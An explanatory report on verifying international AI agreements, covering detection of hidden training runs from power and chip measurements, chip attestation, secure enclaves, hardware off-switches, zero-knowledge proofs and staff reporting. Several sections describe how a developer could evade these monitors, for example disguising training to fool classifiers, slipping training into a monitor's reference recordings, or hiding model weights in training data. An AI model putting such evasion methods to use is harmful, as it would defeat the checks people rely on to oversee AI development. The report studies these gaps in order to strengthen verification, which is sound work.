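Both systems seem good enough for a trial on real training jobs, but neither is ready to check a frontier run. Both teams tested fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model and takes far less computing than training one from scratch, and Su and colleagues mostly trained about 25 million weights of a larger model. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips, some of which fail and force engineers to restart or change settings. The developer would have to record all of that accurately enough for the facility to repeat it.

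### Forbidden and unrecorded work

A developer can pass every check while openly breaking the agreement. If it truthfully records a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the limit is 10²⁶, the replay will match the record. Cankaya and colleagues therefore use a separate stage to determine whether the work was allowed. The auditor can check a FLOP limit just by adding up the operations, but a cap on capabilities research requires someone to judge what an experiment was for. Re-running the experiment doesn't help with this, because it gives the same numbers whatever the purpose.

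The developer could also design a job that looks permitted but conceals a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues give the example of training data that hides the weights of a finished model, along with code that copies them into place. The declared run would then appear to produce a model that the developer had trained elsewhere. They suggest requiring training code to follow a standard structure, which would make direct copying much harder, and having another AI model inspect the code and data. But developers often invent new training methods, so a strict structure could hinder legitimate research.

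Re-running records also can't reveal work that the developer never recorded. An inventory of chips and a record of the data centre's traffic can reveal some of this work, but a secret training run that stays inside the building may appear in neither, though it would still use a great deal of electricity.

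## Detecting hidden training from power and chip measurements

A chip draws electric current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers customers, so an auditor can look for training without seeing any code or data. Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs examples through the model. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, it calculates how each weight should change. In the optimiser update, it changes the weights, which mostly involves moving numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly drops. Answering customers, known as inference, involves only forward passes.

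Chips that train a model together slow down at the same moments to exchange gradients, so their power draw falls and rises together. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) estimates that computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, which often lasts about a second. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large cluster's power draw can fall by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an illustrative swing of 67 megawatts for 100,000 chips. Such swings can show up on the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a cycle of about 2.5 seconds in records from Dominion, an American utility, that at first looked like a grid stability problem. Inference has no such rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at random and the software keeps regrouping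 them.

### Built-in counters and outside probes

AI chips have built-in counters for power, temperature and memory use, which are free to read. But the developer's own software delivers the readings, so the developer could make up numbers or replay old ones from a permitted job. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) instead uses a coil clamped around a chip's power cables to pick up the magnetic field of the current. If the auditor owns the coil, and nobody moves it or powers the chip through another cable, the developer can change the reading only by changing what the chip does. The auditor would probably need someone on site to ensure this.

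A probe could also leak a model's structure and even its weights, which researchers have recovered from similar measurements. But detecting training takes much less detail than Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. They took 10 million readings a second, and their results got only slightly worse when they kept one reading in 256. The developer could therefore insist on a slower probe, which should leak less.

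### Classifiers taught with forbidden work

Software called a classifier can sort new recordings of these measurements into training, inference and other work by comparing them with labelled examples of each. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier built from 1,404 recorded jobs on nine types of Nvidia chips. It read nine built-in counters once a second and identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. This result applies only if the developer can't tamper with the counters.

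The classifier caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If an auditor checked 10,000 recordings, 100 of which contained hidden training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 of those and wrongly flag about 303 others. Only about a quarter of the flagged recordings would contain hidden training.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier used five-second recordings from their probe. It was 97 percent accurate on model families it had not been trained on, but they tested only one chip, an Nvidia H200.

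Both classifiers did much worse against some disguises. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to hide training and then taught their classifier to recognise them. It caught every disguise it had examples of, but only 43 to 87 percent of cases using the hardest disguises it had no examples of, which exploited knowledge of how it worked. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99 percent of cases using three unfamiliar disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent using a fourth, which mixed a light form of training with inference. Adding a rule that looks for the dip during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98 percent. But they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so this improvement is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect other new disguises.

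But Gargiulo and Kulp's methods of disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent, so a developer using them would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to process the same data.

A classifier can also mistake honest work for training. Tom Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and tested them on new recordings. The version taught to recognise disguised training classed every recording of a model reading customers' prompts as training. The other version rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. The new recordings differed technically from the original ones, so this wasn't a fair test of accuracy, but it does show that an auditor can't assume a classifier will work at a new site.

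### Learning only the declared work

The alternative is a signature check, in which the auditor records the declared work on the developer's own chips and later flags anything that looks different, without having to guess how a developer might hide training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published in November, tested this idea experimentally with a current probe. Kimpson found no earlier experimental test.

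Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electric current from one H200 running a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor learned the normal pattern of this work from one set of recordings, then scored each new five-second stretch of current for how unusual it was. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of a separate set of declared recordings scored above it. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive stretches exceeded the threshold, so that a single blip would not trigger it.

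The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had not learned from any examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

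The detection results are very good, but the false-alarm rate is much less certain than it looks. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the single false alarm came during that idle time. There were no alarms in the remaining half hour or so of declared inference, but that is too short a period to rule out a true rate of up to about 6 an hour. Kimpson also didn't test disguises designed to beat this check, or the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's method. Even among the disguises tested, the best-hidden training scored only slightly higher than declared work.

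An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor's alarm was on almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a job that ran the steps of training but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which calls for an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

This method suits a data centre that runs a few models for customers. At a research site, engineers start new kinds of jobs every day, so almost every job would be undeclared. Even for inference, Kimpson didn't test how many recordings an auditor would need if a developer served many models.

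### Loud and silent failures

A signature check depends on accurate recordings of declared work. Kimpson deliberately spoiled the recordings in several ways, with the results below. In a loud failure, the check raises alarms on honest work, so the auditor knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, the check misses hidden training and raises no more alarms than a working check would.

| Recordings of declared work | Effect on hidden training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
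|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm | None |
| Text generation only | Still flagged, but often lost among false alarms | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Idle time used to set the threshold but missing from the fit | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold recordings | Best-hidden type missed completely | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
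| Training makes up 7% of the fit | Ordinary full training missed, a lighter form still caught | No sign of a problem | Silent |

In the third case, the software had never learned what idle time looked like, so it gave idle time very high scores. Those scores raised the threshold so much that training passed too. This could happen without any cheating if an inspector forgot to teach the software one kind of work.

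In the fourth case, adding 90 seconds of training to Kimpson's roughly 28 minutes of threshold recordings was enough to cheat the test. The auditor therefore has to control the chip while making the recordings. Re-running the declared work afterwards, as in the previous section, would confirm that the work happened but would not rule out other work running at the same time. Similarly, arms inspectors who compare warheads with a reference warhead first have to establish that the reference is genuine.

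An auditor can look for silent failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. A working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, while the one that failed because of idle time flagged 0.17 percent, so a single test would have exposed it. But the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its threshold recordings would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training even though it missed the best-hidden type. The auditor should therefore write the test jobs and make some closely resemble declared work. Even then, a pass shows only that the monitor can catch the kinds of training in the test.

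### From one chip to 100,000

If one alarm per 8.8 hours held independently for each of 100,000 chips, the auditor would face

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour.

If each false alarm took ten minutes to investigate, about 1,900 people would have to be on duty at all times. To limit the whole site to one false alarm a day, each chip would have to average one about every 274 years.

This estimate extrapolates from one alarm on one chip, and Kimpson didn't test a probe on several chips at once. The real number could be much lower, or much higher if busy chips raise more false alarms than idle ones. Still, it shows that an auditor can't investigate every alarm separately.

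The auditor could instead count how many chips are in alarm at the same time. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment. The auditor could set the limit at 100 chips, which false alarms alone would almost never exceed. A hidden training run on 1,000 chips would far exceed that limit. A run on fewer than about 70 chips would usually stay under it, but at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, it would take more than 11 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

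This works only if false alarms are independent, and a software update could change the current in every chip at once. The patterns can also drift from day to day. When Kimpson used about four minutes of text generation from one day as the reference, the check flagged 29 percent of text generation from other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same recording. Similar drift across a whole site could set off false alarms on tens of thousands of chips at once. Recording the reference over several days reduces the problem, but the auditor would need to record it again after each major update.

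Putting probes on a random sample of chips would also cut the number of alarms. With 300 probes, the auditor would have a 95 percent chance of covering at least one chip in a hidden run that used 1 percent of the site, and would face about 34 false alarms an hour. But the developer could keep its hidden jobs off any chip with a visible probe. To prevent this, every chip would need an identical sealed housing, and only some of the housings would contain a probe.

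### One meter for many chips

A single meter on a building's power supply would avoid most of this work. Chips training a model together draw more power at the same moments, so the combined signal from 10,000 chips is 10,000 times as large as the signal from one. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out, so they grow only about a hundredfold.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that tracks the rhythm of training in a datacentre's power use, even when that rhythm speeds up and slows down. In their simulations, a meter taking two readings a second was enough to catch at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, an honest site would still set off about three alarms a day, so they also combined the evidence from a whole day and aimed for one false alarm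 per 1,000 days. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well.

These figures come from simulated power data, not a real data centre. The smallest hidden run in the simulations used a fifth of the power going to AI work, so a run on 5 percent of a site's chips might go unnoticed. Metering smaller groups of chips would help detect such runs. Some legitimate inference, such as processing a large batch of requests together, could set off false alarms because its power use rises and falls much as it does in training.

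Developers also have a good reason to remove the rhythm, since large power swings can harm the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster where software ran dummy calculations during the quiet phases, which removed the training pulses completely. Other systems smooth the power with equipment outside the chips. An auditor could avoid that smoothing by placing the meter between the equipment and the chips, but this wouldn't work against dummy calculations. In the simulations, the method still detected training despite a similar kind of smoothing. Until someone repeats that result at a real site, a flat power reading is weak evidence that nobody is training.

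### What total power use can show

Chips that the auditor doesn't know about have no probes, but they still need electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a group of 16 H100 chips, including cooling, uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. A site like that would stand out on its own electricity meter because it draws power day and night, while most businesses use much less after closing. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used comparable methods to find hidden cannabis farms of about the same size and cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

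Parshall's method couldn't directly detect chips that share a meter with a much larger power user, such as a factory, so inspectors would have to visit sites that might host such chips. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take roughly 30,000 visits a year, about as many as current US workplace safety inspections.

Total power use is a much poorer guide to hidden training within a declared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing a site's actual power use with what its declared chips should need. This can help reveal extra chips, but it doesn't show how much work the declared chips did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 chip varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the number format and the data. A developer could therefore use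 less energy on its declared work than the auditor expects and use the rest for hidden work. In the paper's experiments, hidden work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity fitted within the energy that an honest job could have used. The worst-case estimate was 116 percent, which can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work.

Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would cut the worst case to about 34 percent. Stricter assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power would bring it down to 6 percent. These figures are for single chips, and Kimpson and colleagues haven't worked out how to extend them to a whole data centre. Re-running the work also hardly helps unless the auditor knows the chip's clock speed, because a chip uses more energy per operation at higher speeds. An auditor might measure the speed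 with an antenna beside the rack, require the developer to fix it, or have the chip report it in a form that nobody can forge, but none of these methods is ready to use.

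## Chips that report on themselves and cryptographic proofs

An AI chip could report its own clock speed, the software it ran and the number of operations it performed, so the auditor wouldn't have to infer them from power readings. But the developer controls the chip, so the auditor needs a reason to believe the report. Engineers can build the chip to sign its reports in a way its owner can't forge. Alternatively, the developer can supply a mathematical proof that the auditor can check without trusting any of the developer's hardware.

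### How a chip signs a report

A signed report of this kind is an attestation. Producing and checking one takes four steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives the chip a secret key that software can't read. The maker also vouches for a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them.
2. When the chip starts, built-in code hashes each piece of software before running it. Engineers call these fingerprints measurements.
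3. The auditor sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the measurements, so the developer can't pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the public key and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.

If someone finds a security hole in an approved program, the auditor removes that version's fingerprint from the list, and chips still running it fail the next check.

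The measurements show which software the chip loaded, but not what the software is doing. If the approved program can run any model, the report looks the same whether the program is running a tested model or a forbidden one. The program therefore has to add a fingerprint of the model's weights to the report.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that attestation moves the auditor's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues like timing or power use. Researchers have found such leaks in several products, along with ways to interfere with protected software from outside or mislead it about where its memory is. Most of these products protect customers' data on a cloud company's machines. An AI developer may own the chips and keep them in its own building for years, which would give it more time and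 better access than most attackers have. If it extracted the key from a single chip, it could sign any report in that chip's name.

### Evaluations inside an enclave

An auditor doesn't want to show a developer its test questions, and the developer doesn't want to give the auditor its model's weights. Both could instead send their files to a secure enclave, whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of this approach.

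The enclave first creates a pair of encryption keys and produces an attestation that covers its software and public key. Once both sides have checked it, the developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its questions and test code, so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave runs the test and outputs one overall score. It signs the score together with fingerprints of the model, questions and code, and publishes the signed record in a public log. Later, a customer can use the model in another enclave and receive a signed record showing that the reply came from the model that received that score.

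Publishing only a score also protects the weights if the auditor's test code is malicious. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can leak at most about 10 bits.

The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion weights. Its enclave couldn't use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, so it used an ordinary processor. The table compares this setup with a GPU outside an enclave.

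| | Enclave | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs on a safety test | 2.4% | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's ratio of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Generating a million tokens for a test would take more than six days in the enclave and cost $58, which is slow but affordable. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times on GPUs that support enclaves, but when they wrote, an enclave could not span several GPUs, which ruled out frontier models.

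The accuracy figures are a bigger concern because the prototype tested a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. The enclave can attest that the copy came from the original, but the copy may be less capable, so a test for dangerous abilities could miss some that the full model has.

Training needs even more memory than running a model, which is why Jin and colleagues use an enclave only to replay sampled blocks.

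### A processor that watches the AI chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would extend attestation from the software a chip loads to the work it does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a "guarantee processor" on the device that can produce verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. According to Ansari, the processor would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, and all instructions and data going in or out would pass through the processor.

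A claim could be that the chip performed a certain number of operations in March, or that it won't take part in a future training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. In a run of that size on 30,000 chips, each chip does only about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations, so a limit on individual chips wouldn't work. The guarantee processors would have to identify which chips were working together and add up their operations without counting any twice.

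This would do much to solve the problem in the first section's example, where the developer had 80 million undeclared chip-hours. If every chip had to submit a signed count of its operations, the auditor could compare the total with the declared jobs and investigate any chip that failed to report. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other verification method they studied. The auditor would still need another way to find chips that had no guarantee processor.

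Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, memory use and network traffic, so adapting those counters would be the cheapest option. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest design against a developer that wants to cheat. A guarantee processor would be easier to protect because it has one sealed boundary, but an attacker who breached that boundary would defeat the whole system. Ansari also found no published estimate of how much a guarantee processor would slow the chip down.

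Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began now, the chips would therefore come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Baker and colleagues note that engineers could fit some versions around existing chips, which might be quicker, but the strongest versions require new hardware next to the chip.

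### Reporting a breach or preventing it

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hardware that supports verifiable reporting from hardware that enforces a policy. A reporting chip could prove where it is or how much compute a training run used. If the run used more compute than the limit, people would decide what to do, whereas an enforcing chip would stop working.

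*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an enforcing design in which small circuits inside the chip check for a valid licence. An authority signs each licence, and a random number from the chip prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. According to Ansari, each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat all of them.

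Enforcement is useful when a violation would be over before anyone could react. The 50,000 hidden chips described in an earlier section could exceed the EU's training threshold in six days, which is less time than most investigations take. But whoever holds the licence keys could switch off every chip that depends on them. A government could do this to a rival country's data centres during a trade dispute, or a criminal who had stolen the keys could demand a ransom.

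Baker and colleagues therefore recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. How much protection this gives depends on what the approval is for. Suppose that the United States, China and a neutral body each hold a key, and that chips stop when their licence expires:

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| All three | One | Any party can shut everyone down |
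| Two of three | Two | Two parties can combine against the third |
| One of three | Three | Any party can protect a violator |

Two of three looks like the best compromise, but a country might still refuse to install chips that two outsiders could disable. It would probably find reporting much easier to accept. Most of the commitments described so far need only reporting, because the parties can respond to a breach through courts, sanctions or withdrawal from the agreement.

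Whoever controls a guarantee processor's software might be able to copy models or customers' conversations, because the processor handles all the data that enters or leaves the chip. The processor would be safer if it could release only a few agreed totals and if every party had to sign any change to its software. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips for months, which would exempt universities and most businesses.

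### Trusting the people who made the chip

These designs assume that the chip matches its published blueprint. Many companies handle a chip before it reaches a data centre, and NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) explains that the risks vary by stage. Hidden malicious circuits, known as hardware Trojans, are more likely to be added during design and early manufacturing, while side-channel attacks usually happen once the chip is in use.

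*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to protect a chip from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique is enough. Cankaya and colleagues, citing this survey, list some of the threats. A component bought from another company could contain a Trojan, someone could swap a piece of silicon when the chip is packaged, or a factory could alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors. A software update can't repair such changes, so Cankaya and colleagues designed their network device to work without a processor that both sides have to trust.

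Ilhan and colleagues recommend several overlapping protections, with the strictest checks for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. They also call for neutral bodies to verify chips and for ways manufacturers can share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

An auditor could get some protection by taking apart and scanning a random sample of chips. If a developer had arranged for 1 percent of its chips to sign false reports, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem, and a scan of the wiring might not reveal chemical changes.

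Running the same evaluation in enclaves on chips from different makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, would help with some tests because each party could rely on the enclave it trusts. A false result would then go unnoticed only if both enclaves produced it. But both would hold the weights and test questions, so a flaw in either could expose them.

Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to resist every attack. It may be enough that the auditor can tell when someone has tampered with it, as with the IAEA's seals on nuclear equipment. This standard is reasonable for an enclosure that inspectors visit regularly, but it doesn't help against a Trojan inserted at the factory, because the auditor would have no untouched version to compare the hardware with.

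### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a developer claims that two balls are different colours, but the auditor is colour-blind and can't tell them apart. The auditor hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The developer then has to say whether they were swapped.

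The developer is always right if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, with a one in two chance of being right each time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the auditor can be almost certain that the colours differ, but still doesn't know what they are.

Proofs about AI models rely on random challenges too. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. If each has 10,000 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes 10¹² individual multiplications. The auditor can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether

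*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

which takes only 3 × 10⁸. If the calculations use remainders after division by a prime number of about 2 billion, a wrong *C* passes with a probability of at most one in 2 billion. The developer must commit to *C* before seeing *r*, since it could otherwise choose an error that cancels out.

Practical systems use more elaborate checks of this kind. The developer commits to the weights without revealing them and masks its answers with random numbers. The challenge usually comes from a hash of everything the developer has committed to. The developer can't control that hash, so it can produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

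Unlike an attestation, such a proof doesn't depend on who made the chip. The auditor instead trusts some widely studied mathematical assumptions and the software that checks the proof.

### Proving what a model wrote

A developer can use such a proof to show that a reply came from a particular model, such as one that passed its safety tests. Until recently, these proofs were far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, a well-known 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds per run for a model with 13 billion.

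Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents one of them and compares it with the other, Anthropic's FlashProve.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32.5 billion weights | 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens in about 220 seconds |
| What a proof checks | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | By default, only the token that follows each passage |
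| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Size of a proof | About 135 mebibytes | About 19 megabytes |

Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the whole model. This makes Sable suitable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve protects the weights. Anthropic used a computer to check the mathematical proof of FlashProve's security, but the programs that run it have only been through ordinary testing.

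Size is no longer the main obstacle to proving what a frontier model wrote, even at 400 billion weights. The length of the text it handles may be, since an AI agent can read far more than 1,024 tokens, or even the 16,384 in the longest sequence in Solberg's tests. The number of replies is another problem. Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. At 50 times, a developer that uses 200,000 chips to serve customers would need 10 million more to prove every reply, or 10,000 more to prove one in 1,000.

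An auditor doesn't need that many proofs. At Solberg's price, proofs for the 3,200 random checks in the example from an earlier section would cost about $205. Re-running the same replies would be even cheaper, but the developer would have to send its weights to a secure facility that both sides trust.

A harder problem is that Sable and FlashProve prove statements about a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary from one run to the next. Sable's version of the 32.5-billion-weight model had the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3 percent of the time. A developer could serve customers with the whole-number version, but it was somewhat worse at predicting text, and when handling 32 requests at once it generated text about 21 percent more slowly than a common 8-bit version.

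Song's FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the calculations that the service actually performed, and allows for rounding. But at its default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating would rarely stay within this limit, since switching to a smaller model would make every calculation wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The method has so far been demonstrated mainly on small models, and a full proof for one with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

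### Proving how a developer trained a model

A proof of training could show that a developer followed agreed rules about data and methods without revealing either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the developer used data outside the approved set, skipped a training step or exceeded a quota for some type of data. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents proofs for a common kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights.

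Proving a full training run takes far more computation, because the proof must cover the backward pass and the optimiser update as well as the forward pass, at every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds to prove one step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, and a frontier model has tens of thousands of times as many weights.

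Faster methods may not make proofs of training affordable. If proving a training run cost 50 times as much as the run itself, about the ratio Sable achieves for replies, proving a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3.5 billion chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the proof would cost about $6.9 billion, compared with $138 million for the run. Replaying random segments of the training gives weaker assurance but costs a small fraction of what the original run did.

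Liang and colleagues instead prove how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, because a developer that knew the questions first could train a model to answer them. The developer then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights and a test of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds, based on adding up measurements of the separate operations.

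A cryptographic proof of a model's evaluation score serves much the same purpose as running the evaluation in an enclave, but doesn't require a trusted chip. However, the developer sees the questions, so the auditor can use them only once. The proof also can't show whether the developer kept to a training limit, because a model's score doesn't reveal how much compute was used to train it.

### Choosing between them

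| | Attested enclaves | Guarantee processors | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must trust | Chip maker, supply chain, physical security | The same, plus the enclosure and whoever controls the rules | Mathematical assumptions, proof software |
| Cost | About 48 times a GPU's in one prototype, perhaps 5 times with newer GPUs | Not yet measured | Roughly 40 to 90 times the original work for replies, prohibitive for full training |
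| Use with installed chips | Only chips with the feature | Possible for some versions | Yes |
| Undeclared work | Not shown unless every chip has to report | Shown on every chip that has one | Not shown |
| Readiness | Prototype with a small model | Research and development | Working systems for replies, only small models for full training |

The range for proofs combines Solberg's figures with Anthropic's own figure for FlashProve, which Song cites. Per GPU, proving took about 71 to 93 times as long as a server with eight H100s took to read the text without a proof. Song notes that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which some frontier developers use heavily, lack the enclaves found in GPUs. But a developer can make a zero-knowledge proof on any suitable computer after the original work is done.

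A cryptographic proof shows that the developer has a valid record of a computation, but not which chip performed it or what else that chip did. A developer could prove the computation behind every reply it sent to customers while secretly training a model on other chips. Proofs therefore can't replace signed counts from the chips themselves when an agreement limits training or research compute.

Those counts depend on hardware that chip makers would have to start developing soon. Ansari warns that requiring new features in AI chips is practical only while a few companies make nearly all the chips, and that more companies may be making them by the time the features are ready.

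## What a combination of passed checks is worth

Chips that sign a count of their own work are probably more than five years from wide use, and each of the other methods has a gap that a determined developer could exploit. Auditors will therefore have to combine several imperfect checks. The confidence this gives depends partly on the number of checks, but more on whether a single trick could defeat them all.

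### Six ways to catch a violation

Baker and colleagues group the available methods by similarity into six "layers". Once fully developed, each layer could check everything an agreement needs checked: that declared work is real, that the rules allow it, that known chips did nothing else, and that there are no unknown chips. Three layers use equipment and three use people.

| Layer | Evidence | What could defeat it |
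|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | A flaw in the chip, a dishonest supplier |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Traffic that never crosses a tap |
| Sensors, with re-running of declared work | Power use and other measurements, reproduced results | Work small enough to fit in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports from staff | A small, loyal group of violators |
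| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict the declarations | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages, hacking | Good counter-intelligence |

If six independent layers each caught half of all violations, one violation in 64 would escape them all. The layers that rely on people also make the equipment harder to defeat. A developer trying to get around its chips' security features needs someone to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or slip an altered design into production. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design takes several approvals, so many people in the company would normally know about the change.

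But the layers are only "largely independent", and some share weaknesses. Taps and sensors may send their data to the same secure facility for analysis, so anyone who corrupted that facility could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees. Intelligence agencies can work without the developer's cooperation, but other parties can't easily check the agencies' reports.

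### What staff know

Employees know things that sensors don't record. The researcher who designed an experiment, for example, knows whether it was meant to produce a more capable model. Staff may also know about a data centre missing from the inventory, or about an order to keep a project out of the logs.

Large projects involve many people who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out maintenance workers, suppliers and others who might notice one too. Some kinds of cheating require rare skills. One expert estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, so an auditor might be able to give most of them a chance to report.

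Unlike a whistleblower, an employee in an interview may reveal a violation by accident, for example by describing a training run that doesn't match the developer's declaration. Interviews would work better with reliable lie detectors, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments and employers could abuse them.

Both methods need a safe place to talk. A government hiding a violation could film its engineers at work or tamper with their computers, and ordinary anonymous internet services don't protect against that. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer regularly send relevant employees to an office guarded by the auditor. All visits would be the same length, so a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. At a company with 100,000 employees, only those most likely to know something would go.

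Employees also need to see what their employer has declared so that they can report any lies. An engineer could read the declarations about her own work at the office, on a computer loaded with the developer's files. Representatives of both sides would supervise the room, but neither could see her screen. The auditor would take a fingerprint of the files to confirm they matched the declarations it had received.

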